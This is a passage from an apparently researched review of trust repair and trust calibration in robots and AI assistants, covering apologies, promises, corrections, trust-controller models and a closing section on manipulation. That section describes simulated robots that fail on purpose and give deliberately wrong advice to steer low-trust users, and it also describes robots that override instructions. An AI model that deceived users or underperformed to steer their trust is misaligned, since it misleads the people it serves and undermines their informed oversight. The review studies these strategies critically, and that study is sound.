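After the apology, participants regained 44 percent of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38 percent in the counting task. These percentages depend on the baseline. Participants gave the robot an average trust rating of 65.3 before working with it, and measured against that baseline, trust recovered completely in the delivery task.

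Naderi and colleagues had no comparison group in which the robot stayed silent, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Trust fell slightly during the pause after the apology, which is one reason to doubt that time alone caused the recovery. But a second rating can differ from the first for other reasons. For example, participants who have just heard a robot ask for a second chance may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

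Ratings from the delivery task suggest that after the apology, people mainly felt better about the robot's manner. Naderi and colleagues grouped their questionnaire items into themes. Ratings of warmth and interaction, such as how friendly the robot seemed, fell to the mid-60s after the failure and rose to the high 70s after the apology. Ratings of competence and consistency fell further, to the low 50s, and recovered only to the low 60s. This is sensible, because a sad face gives no evidence about whether the robot can find the right brick. An overall score that combines warmth and competence can therefore rise much more than expectations of performance do. De Visser and colleagues would call the difference relationship equity, a store of goodwill that is separate from reliability.

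The apology also did not help everyone, which the average does not show. Naderi and colleagues looked separately at the five participants with the most positive attitudes to robots and the five with the most negative ones. In the delivery task, the apology made no difference to the optimists' trust and lowered the pessimists' trust further. Some pessimists said that on a noisy site with little time, immediate action would be worth more than an apology. Some optimists found it odd that a robot with a dog-like face spoke like a human. Groups of five are too small to establish a pattern, but an apology takes time that a worker could spend getting the right brick, and studies of single sentences can miss this drawback.

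Researchers can separate trust from politeness by checking whether people rely on the system afterwards. Naderi and colleagues asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. Ninety percent said yes after one failure, and 63 percent after two. This is closer to reliance than a rating is, but participants risked nothing by agreeing, and the robot had just asked them the same question. The study also had no silent robot for comparison, so we can't tell how many would have agreed anyway.

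In the taxi task, the responses changed trust without a matching change in reliance. Quinn found no significant effect of the type of failure, the type of response or the combination of the two on how much participants said they had relied on TED. These self-reports could have missed a change in behaviour, but if the 8-point difference in trust had mattered much to the drivers, it would probably have affected their answers.

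People's trust ratings can conflict with their behaviour. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) measured trust in a robot with questionnaires and through people's behaviour in a game. People trusted the robot more in the game when it had a modern synthetic voice, but favoured its default voice in the questionnaires. The same study found that justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all worked as repair strategies. A sounder test would compare what people do after each response with what they do after silence, in a task where misplaced trust leaves them worse off.

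### Timing

The clearest evidence that words can change behaviour comes from Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), who simulated an emergency in which people decided whether to follow a robot that had already failed as a guide. Quinn reports that the robot's apologies and promises affected reliance only when it made them immediately before the decision. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), fewer people followed the robot out of the building when it attempted the repair straight after the failure.

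The result suggests that the effect of an apology fades quickly or that people forget the apology by the time they have to choose. A short delay would make little difference if the apology had permanently changed their estimate of the robot's reliability. A rating taken just after an apology could therefore overstate how much people will trust the robot when they next have to choose.

An explanation can also come at the moment of the apparent failure. *When Robots Say No* considers a robot that refuses an instruction and explains why. Without an explanation, the person who gave the instruction may think the robot is malfunctioning or following its own priorities. Explaining the refusal immediately could prevent some of the loss of trust, leaving less to repair. The paper cites work by Nayyar and Wagner, which found that well-timed explanations increase trust in a robot.

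Timing matters less for someone who will keep using the system whatever it says. In the earlier illustration of a 90 percent reliable system, a failure lowers settled trust from 0.69 to 0.55, and it takes 8 successes to make up the loss. If an apology immediately restored 44 percent of the loss, as in the delivery task, trust would rise to 0.61, and 5 successes would make up the rest. The apology would save only three successes, and that assumes the whole rise in the delivery task was due to the apology and lasted.

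A brief effect could have lasting consequences for someone who has stopped using the system. In the example based on Gao and Lee's model, the locked-out operator's preference for the repaired machine settled at 0.10, and they would return to it only if their preference rose above 0.27. An explanation that raised trust by 0.18 for a single step, at the moment of choice, would be enough to bring them back. The operator would then see the machine working, and their trust would climb without further persuasion.

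The same well-timed sentence would also persuade an operator to rely again on a machine that nobody had repaired. In an evacuation, the result could be much worse than a few bad batches of juice. A robot that has just guided people badly may do so again, so an apology that persuades them to follow it helps only if the robot can now lead them to an exit.

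## What happens after repeated failures, and does better performance repair more than words?

A machine that has failed once will probably fail again, and by then its user may already have heard one apology. Repeated failures test whether repaired trust lasts, and whether words restore trust as well as better performance does.

### Three errors and four strategies

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had each participant work with a robot that made errors and responded with one of four strategies: apologising, denying responsibility, explaining or promising to improve. The study had 240 participants and the robot made three errors, according to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information press release.

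No strategy fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence equally well, but they did not restore belief in its ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective. In Naderi and colleagues' study of a construction robot, an apology after one failure similarly restored more of the robot's perceived warmth than of its perceived competence.

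*When Robots Say No* points out that the errors may have come too close together for a repair to work before the next one. Full restoration of trust may also be the wrong standard for a robot that keeps failing. In a related experiment by the same two researchers, the robot picked the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth tries out of ten. Suppose someone estimates the robot's chance of success by counting results, starting at 0.5 as if they had already seen one success and one failure. Their estimate is 0.75 just before the first error, 0.70 just before the third and 0.64 after it. The estimate doesn't return to 0.75, even though every result gets equal weight. In the press release, Robert links the finding to the adage "three strikes and you're out", but lower trust after three errors could be ordinary learning rather than a limit on forgiveness.

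The counting person also loses less trust with each error: 0.15 at the first, 0.09 at the second and 0.06 at the third. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reports that Nesset and colleagues found the same pattern in people, whose trust fell most sharply after the first failure.

### Belief in a robot's mind

The box-picking experiment had 400 participants in five groups of 80. One group's robot made no errors, and another's made errors but stayed silent. Each of the other three robots gave one response after every wrong box: an apology, a denial or a promise to do better. Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot was of conscious experience, such as joy or pain, and of intentional action, such as planning. They rated their trust before and after each error.

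Apologies and denials worked better among people who attributed more conscious experience to the robot, and for those people both strategies kept working after repeated errors. Promises showed no clear relationship with attributed conscious experience. Beliefs about intention made no detectable difference to any strategy, which is surprising because a promise would seem to need an intention.

The researchers measured these beliefs but did not assign them, so people who see feelings in robots may simply be more forgiving. That would not fully explain why the relationship was significantly weaker for promises than for apologies. The sample was also unusually attentive, because the researchers replaced 296 people who failed attention checks.

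*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that apologies, denials and promises from a human-like robot led to lower ratings of its integrity than the same words from a machine-like one. According to a summary on CPS-VO, an online research archive, another experiment with three errors found that people's attitudes made the most difference to trust repair after the second error, and affected promises more than the other repair strategies.

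### Broken promises

A promise to do better can raise trust, but it can also make another failure more damaging, because that failure breaks the promise. *Oops, I Did It Again* reviews two results that seem to conflict. Karli and colleagues found that a robot's promise raised trust significantly more than a simple explanation did. Nesset and colleagues found that when a robot failed again after a promise, trust fell further than when it had not responded to its first failure.

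Both can be true, because a promise may raise trust now and lower it later. In the example of the 90 percent reliable system, suppose a promise after a failure raises trust from 0.55 to 0.61. After nine successes and another failure, only 0.03 of that gain is left. If breaking the promise lowers trust by more than 0.03 beyond the drop from the failure itself, the user now trusts the system less than if it had made no promise. An unreliable system reaches this point sooner because it fails again sooner.

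In Esterwood and Robert's experiment with 240 people, promises worked about as well as apologies and explanations after repeated errors, so the experiment does not show that broken promises do special damage. But this result compares promises with other repair strategies, whereas Nesset and colleagues compared them with silence. An apology can also imply that the robot will improve, so another error may undermine it in much the same way as a promise.

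### The same failure or a new one

*Oops, I Did It Again* also reports an experiment on whether people react differently to repeated and varied failures. Its 54 participants, mostly students and university staff, solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, fitting seven shapes into an outline. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, in one of three ways:

- it froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece;
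- it put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged;
- it failed to grip a piece but carried on as if it were holding it.

Eighteen people saw the same kind of failure three times, and 36 saw each kind once. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. After the second failure, trust rose slightly among people who saw the same kind again and fell slightly among those who saw a new kind. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

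People did rate the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind than after a repeat, but the difference was only just significant and had disappeared by the third failure. The paper's conclusion that varied failures reduce trust more therefore rests on a trend. It is still plausible, as the paper suggests, that different faults make the whole machine seem unreliable, while a repeated fault seems to come from one part.

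The robot's reaction to its failure had a clearer effect. Each participant met three versions:

- it carried on without comment;
- it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised for any trouble and asked the person to fix it if necessary;
- it named the error, apologised and, unless the failure was a freeze, corrected it.

When the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, trust was significantly higher after either acknowledgement than after silence. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague acknowledgement and the full one, although only the full one came with a correction. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the words. But acknowledging the failure was also evidence of competence, because a robot that can't detect an empty gripper will probably miss other errors too.

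When the robot froze, acknowledging the failure did not help. Some participants had thought the pause was normal processing time, so the acknowledgment may have drawn their attention to a failure they would otherwise have overlooked.

Trust also fell more sharply when the previous failure had been mild. The paper attributes this to surprise, since someone who has seen only a harmless pause expects nothing worse. It adds that a severe failure is especially damaging after a mild one, but the effect of that combination was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19).

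### Is predictable failure easier to live with?

The tangram experiment can't show whether people prefer predictable failures to rarer, unpredictable ones, because everyone saw three failures in six puzzles. Some longer studies reviewed in the same paper suggest that predictability may help. Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. In a study by Benford and colleagues, dancers who at first found a robot unpredictable gradually came to trust it as they learned its patterns.

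*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports a single experiment with a robot that helps people bathe. Participants' ratings of its reliability, technical competence and understandability fell when it began to make errors, then returned almost to their starting levels although the errors continued. The cause is unclear, but participants may have learned what to expect or decided that the errors were minor. A model in which every failure has the same effect would not predict such a full recovery.

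A predictable system can be more useful than a more reliable one. Suppose one system misreads 10 invoices in every 100, always the handwritten ones, while another misreads 4 at random. Checking an invoice and correcting any error takes a minute. With the first system, a user can catch every error in 10 minutes by checking only the handwritten invoices. With the second, they must either spend 100 minutes checking everything or let 4 errors through. The first system is better for this user if each missed error would take more than two and a half minutes to deal with later.

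Users gain this advantage only once they have learned the pattern from repeated failures of the same kind. They should then trust the system almost completely with typed invoices and not at all with handwritten ones. Lee and See would call this high functional specificity. A single value of *T* can't represent it, so an overall trust rating may miss what people have learned from repeated failures.

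### A "model update" that was only a message

Another experiment appears to show that visibly better performance repairs trust better than any words. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 150 people identified shapes and another 150 identified animals, all with help from a simulated AI. Half the items were familiar, such as circles or cats, so participants could see when the AI was wrong. The rest were invented shapes or obscure animals.

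The AI was right 80 percent of the time in the first ten trials, 20 percent in the next ten and 80 percent in the last ten. Before the last ten, it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced a "model update" or said nothing. By then, trust on a seven-point scale had fallen from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. By the end, trust in the AI that announced an update was higher than before the errors.

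The extra trust in this experiment came from the update message. The update consisted of that message and a six-second pause, and the AI's accuracy improved by the same amount in every group, including the one in which it said nothing. The experiment therefore separates the message from later performance unusually well. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) nevertheless cites the result as evidence that showing real improvement works better than promising it.

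That extra trust was about 0.7 points over silence in both tasks, roughly as much as trust had fallen during the run of bad answers. A promise did no better than silence. An apology was clearly better than a denial, but its advantage over silence was only about 0.3 points and could be due to chance. After a denial, trust stayed about as low as when the AI had been wrong 80 percent of the time, even though the AI was now right 80 percent of the time.

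Better performance alone partly restored trust in the silent group, but did not bring it back to its original level within ten trials. Participants had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting the AI's answer on an unfamiliar item if the AI had just been right about a familiar one.

An update may be more persuasive than a promise because it gives people a reason to disregard the old record. Suppose a participant estimates the AI's reliability by counting right and wrong answers, starting from 0.5 as before. After the first ten trials, their estimate is 0.75. If they count all 30 trials, it ends at 0.59. If they believe the AI is now a different system and count only the last ten, it returns to 0.75. Ignoring the earlier trials is sensible if the update is real. Pareek and colleagues did not test the message with an AI that stayed bad, so their experiment can't show how long people would have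 kept believing it.

### Correcting the error itself

A correction is better evidence than a promise because the user can see it. *Oops, I Did It Again* describes work by Lane and colleagues in which a robot restored more trust by correcting its mistakes without asking than by waiting for permission or doing nothing. In an online study by another team, people reported more trust in a robot that attempted a repair, even imperfectly, than in a robot that did nothing.

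Sen and Lee studied corrections made with words alone. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a chatbot that made small talk and then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by about the same amount. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.8 when another source did. Ratings of its expertise showed a similar gap. People who had disclosed more about themselves also changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. This is what we would expect from De Visser and colleagues' idea of relationship equity, in which goodwill affects how a person interprets what happens next.

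Sen and Lee's data don't establish their conclusion that self-correction avoids damage to the chatbot's credibility, because participants rated credibility only at the end and no group had an error-free or uncorrected chatbot. Self-correction could have raised trust, preserved it or only limited the loss. The chatbot also made only one error and had no later chance to do better or worse, so the study compares ways of delivering a correction but doesn't test whether later performance repairs trust more than words do.

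### Three ways a message could affect trust

A message after a failure could do any of the following:

- **lift** trust, raising its current level and nothing else;
- **reweight** later events, changing how strongly each success or failure affects trust;
- **retain** the user, so that they see enough results to learn how good the system is.

A lift in trust fades if the person keeps using the system and sees its results, because the lift doesn't change the level where trust settles. In the illustration with 90 percent reliability, an apology that initially raises trust by 0.06 raises it on average by about 0.03 after 10 uses and 0.002 after 50.

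Reweighting can last longer than a lift because it changes the level at which trust settles. If an explanation persuades someone to take failures less seriously, and *b* falls from 0.20 to 0.10, settled trust rises from 0.69 to 0.82. If a broken promise instead raises *b* to 0.30, settled trust falls to 0.60. Trust stays at these levels only as long as the person keeps reacting in the new way. If a message softens the reaction to only one failure, its effect fades as a lift's does.

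Pareek and colleagues measured trust ten trials after the update message, so we can't tell from their data which of these effects it had. With the illustrative step sizes, a lift in trust would shrink by more than half over ten trials at 80 percent reliability. To leave a difference of 0.7 points, the message would first have had to raise trust by about 1.6 points, more than twice as much as the errors had lowered it. Reweighting therefore seems more likely, though this depends on the invented step sizes.

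A message that keeps people using a tool can have a permanent effect even if they soon forget the message. In the earlier example, 1,000 people try a tool that is right 80 percent of the time and quit when its record falls below their own 70 percent. By the tenth use, 564 of them have quit. If a message persuades everyone to wait for ten results before judging, only 121 quit at that point. More will quit later, but hundreds who would have abandoned a better tool are still using it and can learn its value.

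The same message does limited harm when the tool is bad but people can see its errors. With a tool that is right only 60 percent of the time, each person loses an average of one correct answer over ten uses, and 618 of the 1,000 then stop using it. The message is more dangerous when errors are hard to see, because continued use can build up a trust debt.

### How to tell the effects apart

An experimenter could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to a message or to silence after the same failure, and then controlling what they see next:

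| Effect | What to do after the message | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Keep reliability constant, have everyone continue, and ask for trust after every use | The gap between the groups shrinks steadily to nothing |
| Reweighting | Randomly assign the next result to be a success or a failure | The same result changes trust by different amounts at the same starting level |
| Retention | Let some people stop using the system, and hide its later results from some of those who stop | The gap lasts only when people can stop and can't see what they are missing |

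The 400-person box-picking experiment nearly separated a lift in trust from reweighting. It included a silent robot for comparison, kept the pattern of errors the same and recorded trust before and after each error. But the researchers analysed the change from before an error to after the repair, which combines the damage and the recovery in one number. An extra rating between the error and the message would separate the two. Comparing trust just before the next error would then show how much of any lift remained after two correct boxes.

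Neither that experiment nor the one by Pareek and colleagues could test whether people would keep using the system, because participants kept seeing the robot's boxes or the AI's answers whether or not they trusted them. Yet in the University of Michigan School of Information press release, Esterwood is concerned that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get the opportunity to do better. A test of this would give some participants a system that had improved and others one that had not, and let everyone stop using it when they wanted. A useful message would bring people back to the improved system without keeping them for long with the one that had not improved.

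## Can a system steer its user's trust to the right level, and should it?

A message that brings one user back to a repaired machine can push another deeper into trust debt. To send the right message, a system has to tell these users apart. Engineers treat this as a control problem, like keeping a room at 20 degrees. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. Trust is harder to control because no instrument measures it directly, so a trust controller has to repeat three steps:

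1. estimate the person's trust from their behaviour;
2. predict how each available action would change it;
3. choose the action with the best expected result.

The usual mathematical framework is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the controller has only clues to the person's state. "Markov" means that the current state and the next action are enough to predict what follows, without the earlier history.

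### A robot that varies how much it explains

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built such a controller for an online game. On each mission, the player searched 15 buildings, and on average half of them hid gunmen. A robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour, and its advice was right 70 percent of the time. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second injury penalty if the player met gunmen. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe.

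The controller could change only the robot's *transparency*, meaning how much information came with its advice:

- low transparency gave the robot's finding and the recommended armour;
- medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed;
- high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

Extra information helps people catch the robot's mistakes but takes time to read, so the model includes workload as well as trust.

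| Part of the model | Content |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Observations | Whether the player follows the advice, and how long they take to decide |
| Actions | The advice given, whether the previous advice was right, and the transparency; only transparency is under the controller's control |
| Reward | Minus the seconds that the armour choice costs, and minus the decision time |

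Akash and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from 196 people who played one mission at each level of transparency. Players had an 87 percent chance of starting with high trust. They followed the advice 97.9 percent of the time when their trust was high and rejected it 99.7 percent of the time when their trust was low. The controller updates its estimate of the player's trust after every decision. For example, if it estimates an 87 percent chance of high trust and the player rejects the advice, the estimate falls to 13 percent.

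These figures also show a weakness in the model, which is that its "trust" is almost the same thing as agreement. The model uses nobody's trust ratings. A cautious player who always wears heavy armour would seem to trust the robot when it recommends heavy armour and distrust it when it recommends light armour.

The total reward is a weighted sum:

reward = ζ × armour reward + (1 − ζ) × decision-time reward

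The weight ζ runs from 0 to 1. At 0.50, a second of thinking counts as much as a second lost to the armour choice. At 0.95, a second lost to the armour choice counts 19 times as much as a second of thinking.

The reward doesn't include trust, so the controller isn't rewarded for matching trust to reliability. It changes trust only when that saves time, and the best level of trust depends on the stakes. If advice to wear light armour has a probability *q* of being right, following it takes 3*q* + 23(1 − *q*) seconds on average. This is less than the 7 seconds heavy armour takes only if *q* is above 0.80. With a robot that is right 70 percent of the time, a player who knew nothing else would do best to wear heavy armour in every building.

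With ζ at 0.50, the controller never showed the thermal images. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when the player very probably had high trust, to help the player catch the robot's errors.

Akash and colleagues then tested the controllers on 197 more people in two experiments. Among the fixed settings, high transparency led to the best armour choices but the slowest decisions. The adaptive controllers fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, players chose armour better than with fixed medium transparency but took longer to decide. The controller lets a designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it didn't beat the fixed settings on both. A robot that switched between low and high transparency at random would also produce a compromise. The experiments didn't include one, so we can't tell how much the estimate of trust contributed.

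### Adding perceived risk

People also rely on automation for reasons other than trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, model a driver's trust, perceived risk and workload separately. Each follows a linear rule with its own coefficients:

next value = *a* × current value + *b* × difficulty of the road + *c*

The driver uses the automation if trust or workload is above the driver's threshold for it, or if perceived risk is below the driver's threshold for risk. A driver who doesn't trust the car may therefore still keep the automation on when the road is empty.

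Sixteen people drove a simulator through a town with construction zones and rated all three quantities when they stopped at intersections. The fitted models matched drivers' use of the automation more than 80 percent of the time for 13 of the 16, but for three of those 13, the model predicted that the driver's use would never change. For seven people, Jeevanandam and Jain also fitted models to the first half of the drive and used them to predict the second half. Accuracy was above 80 percent for four of them and 36, 41 and 67 percent for the others.

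The thresholds make trust ratings easier to interpret. A driver with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 is far from taking over, while one with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 is close to it. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest giving the first driver more warning when the car needs them to take control. But their model doesn't yet include anything the car could do to change trust, so it only predicts behaviour. The simulated car also never failed, so nobody in the experiment could have a trust debt.

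Outside experiments, people won't stop to rate their trust, so a system has to infer it, which is hard. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of a person's sessions with an AI assistant. The estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with people's own ratings (0.25 to 0.51), and none reliably identified when trust was very low or very high.

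### Repair, calibration or enough trust?

A controller also needs a target. Take again the user with trust of 0.95 in a system with a reliability of 0.80, and suppose they see a failure. With the illustrative failure step of 0.20, trust falls by a fifth, to 0.76. Three possible targets now lead to different actions:

| Target | Aim | What to do when trust is 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The level of trust before the failure | Raise it to 0.95 |
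| Calibration | Trust equal to reliability | Raise it to 0.80 |
| Satisficing | Enough trust for the task | Nothing if the task needs 0.70; if it needs 0.90, give the user more control |

Repair is the wrong aim here because restoring trust to 0.95 would also restore the debt of 0.15. The failure has already brought trust most of the way to the right level, and an effective apology would undo that. If trust had fallen only to 0.88, calibration would mean lowering it further, just when most designers would want the system to reassure the user.

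Repair makes sense when the earlier trust was warranted and still is. If this user had started with trust of 0.80, repair and calibration would have had the same target. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibrating trust rather than only raising it, and points out that calibration requires measuring trust.

"Satisficing" means settling for what is good enough. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, apply the idea to trust in robots that do dangerous work such as search and rescue. The trust a team needs changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building requires little, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians may require more than it can earn. Webb and Hunt propose raising trust when it is too low for the task and lowering it when the robot is poorly suited to the task. A team can also reduce the trust it needs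 by having a person take over some of the robot's decisions.

Repair and calibration lack this last option because they leave the task as it is. But trust that is high enough for a task may still be undeserved. If a task needs trust of 0.90 and the system's reliability is 0.80, persuading the user to raise their trust to 0.90 would get the job started but create a debt of 0.10. Satisficing is safe only if trust doesn't exceed reliability. Webb and Hunt have not yet tested their proposed framework as a whole.

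An experiment in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) shows why aiming for more trust appeals to designers. Sixteen students directed two robots in a simulated rescue. The robots could disobey an instruction that conflicted with their own assessment. In one condition, the robots inferred trust from the student's commands, disobeyed more often as trust rose, and tried to repair it with explanations and other messages when it was low. Teams in this condition succeeded almost every time, significantly more often than with robots whose independence was fixed, and students sent fewer commands. But only the robots could detect the gas leak that threatened everyone, so the game rewarded students for deferring to them. We can't tell from this experiment how the same strategy would work with robots that were often wrong.

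### Reducing debt before a failure

The *Royal Majesty*'s crew discovered their trust debt by running aground. Designers have tried several ways to reveal such a debt earlier.

**Stated confidence.** A system can show how likely each answer is to be right. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft made more accurate decisions if they saw continually updated confidence values instead of one overall figure for reliability. But monitoring the display all the time can add to workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes. Showing confidence also doesn't prevent overtrust by itself. Srinivasan and Thomason gave doctors an AI assistant whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and the doctors still accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their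 trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower.

**Warnings.** A system can also monitor how people rely on it and give a cue only when they seem to be relying on it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The drone's reliability could change with the weather. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites this work as evidence that occasional cues may be more effective than a constant display.

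Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI that adapted its explanations to the user's trust. Participants answered 30 questions, each first alone and then with the AI's advice. They learned the right answer after each question and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it gave reasons in favour of its answer. In the version with a real language model, which had 30 people in each group, participants with high trust switched to its wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent without the intervention. Those with low trust rejected its right answers 44 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent without it.

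Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them on every question, and in one experiment this led people with high trust to make worse decisions than they did with no explanations. Making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance, but 100 such pauses would take about 17 minutes. All these interventions depended on people's own ratings of their trust, and a system that had to guess trust from behaviour would often intervene at the wrong moment. The results also concern reliance rather than trust, since a pause can stop someone acting on a wrong answer without lowering their trust.

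**Planted errors.** An organisation can insert known errors into a system's output to find out how many its staff catch. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors (55 percent of the largest but only 29 percent of the smallest) and also rejected 10 percent of the correct ratings. A drawback is that the planted errors misdirected 17 percent of the ratings that experts revised after seeing one.

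Planted errors can also reduce trust debt if the organisation reveals them afterwards, because they give people failures to learn from. In the earlier illustration where checking falls as trust rises, trust in a 90 percent reliable system climbs to 1. If a revealed planted error lowers trust as much as a real error that the user notices, one planted error for every 57 ordinary uses would hold average trust at about 0.90. A 99 percent reliable system would need one in about 400 to hold trust at 0.99.

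Planting too many errors would push trust too low. With one planted error for every 10 uses, trust in the 90 percent reliable system would settle at about 0.64, which is 0.26 below its actual reliability. Bainbridge advised against artificial failures because of this danger. The right rate depends on the system's actual reliability, so the organisation has to measure that first. Users might also dismiss an error once they learn that somebody planted it. Planted errors would then measure whether users check the system, without changing their trust much.

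Colleagues can help too, since people may check more when they see others checking.

### The manipulation objection

A system that can move trust towards the right level can also move it away, as Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) show in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*. In their online search game, players decided in each of 10 rounds whether to accept a robot's results before seeing them. One robot performed well in every round, but when it began to warn that it would not identify targets accurately, the number of players who accepted its results fell from 23 to 13. Another robot performed badly in every round, but after it apologised and promised to improve, the number rose from 10 to 18. Players took two rounds to start ignoring these false messages, although they saw the robot's score after every round. The study was small and preliminary, but it suggests that false messages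 could work for much longer where users can't see results.

Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied a robot that clears bottles, a can and a glass from a table while a person watches and can step in. The robot never failed in their experiments with people. It moved the bottles first to build trust, and people then stepped in less often when it reached for the glass.

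Chen and colleagues next computed the best strategy for a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten and could also fail on purpose. This robot starts with the can. If the person doesn't step in, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person will take the glass themselves. In 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a strategy that maximised trust.

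The robot lowers the person's excess trust and saves the glass, which serves their interests as the score defines them. But it does so by giving them the false belief that it can't handle bottles, so they now trust it too little with those. Telling the person that it usually drops glasses would correct their trust in it with the glass without lowering their trust in it with bottles, but the model didn't include that option.

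Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a more direct form of deception. Their simulated robot advised a person whether to wear protective gear. When they assumed that people with low trust do the opposite of what the robot recommends, its best strategy was to give those people the wrong advice on purpose. It also acted to lower trust further, because a person who reliably did the opposite was as easy to steer as one who reliably complied. When they assumed instead that people with low trust ignore the advice and use their own judgement, the robot did not manipulate them.

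Adding a reward for gaining trust through correct advice mostly stopped the manipulation, although it returned at the last site, where there was no future trust to protect. The added reward barely lowered the average mission score when initial trust was 0.67. When initial trust was 0.33, the score fell from −768 to −833 with an accurate robot. The designers also had to notice the manipulation before they could correct it.

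One reply to the objection is that every interface affects trust, even if its designers never thought about it. A confident tone or a hidden error rate also steers people, so a system without a trust controller still influences its users' trust. But this reply doesn't settle which kinds of steering are acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

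Another reply is to allow only honest methods. Srinivasan and Thomason reject any use of trust modelling that misrepresents what the AI believes, and they recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. One method in their own experiments was misleading. When trust was low, they showed users a message for 10 seconds saying the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. This didn't improve users' decisions.

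A practical test is whether a method would still work if the user knew about it. A good reason to doubt an answer is still good when the user knows why the system showed that reason. The fumble with the bottles would stop working, because a person who knew it was deliberate would no longer take it as evidence of clumsiness.

However, an assistant can mislead users without saying anything false if it gives doubters only reasons in favour and believers only reasons against, because neither group sees the whole case. Disclosure helps here only if users can ask for the reasons it left out.

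### Who sets the target, and how can users check it?

In the armour game, Akash and colleagues chose ζ, which set how much a player's injuries mattered compared with thinking time, and the players had no say in it. In commercial products, the company that sets such weights may have interests of its own. Srinivasan and Thomason give the example of a company that sells an AI assistant to clinicians and worries more about overreliance than underreliance, because overreliance could make it liable. A company that earns money from each use might prefer overreliance.

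Webb and Hunt propose settling much of this before a mission. The team would agree in writing which decisions the robot may make, when control passes to a person, and who is responsible. Afterwards, the team would review the logs and ask whether other actions would have worked better. This suits a rescue service, which has commanders and debriefings, better than one person using an app at home. At a minimum, that person needs a way to switch off the trust steering. All 16 of Li and Zhang's participants preferred the robots that managed their trust, but two still wanted a manual override.

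To check whether a system meets the target *T* = *p*, users need evidence of both trust and reliability. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of the system's performance. A user, or an inspector acting for many users, could check a random sample of outputs. If 80 of 100 are correct, reliability is probably between about 0.72 and 0.88. That shows that trust of 0.95 is too high, but not that 0.85 is. Distinguishing 0.85 from 0.80 would take a sample of about 250. Asking users what success rate they expect puts trust on the same scale.

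*CRiDiT* (2026) shows what can go wrong when the two scales differ. This experimental system compared a score for the user's trust with a separate score for its own trustworthiness, and adjusted its behaviour according to the gap. Every session in its logs began with a report that the user trusted the system too little, before any conversation had taken place, because the two scores were on different scales. A controller with this fault would act to raise every user's trust, and its records would appear to justify doing so. An audit therefore has to check the evidence behind each score as well as the scores.

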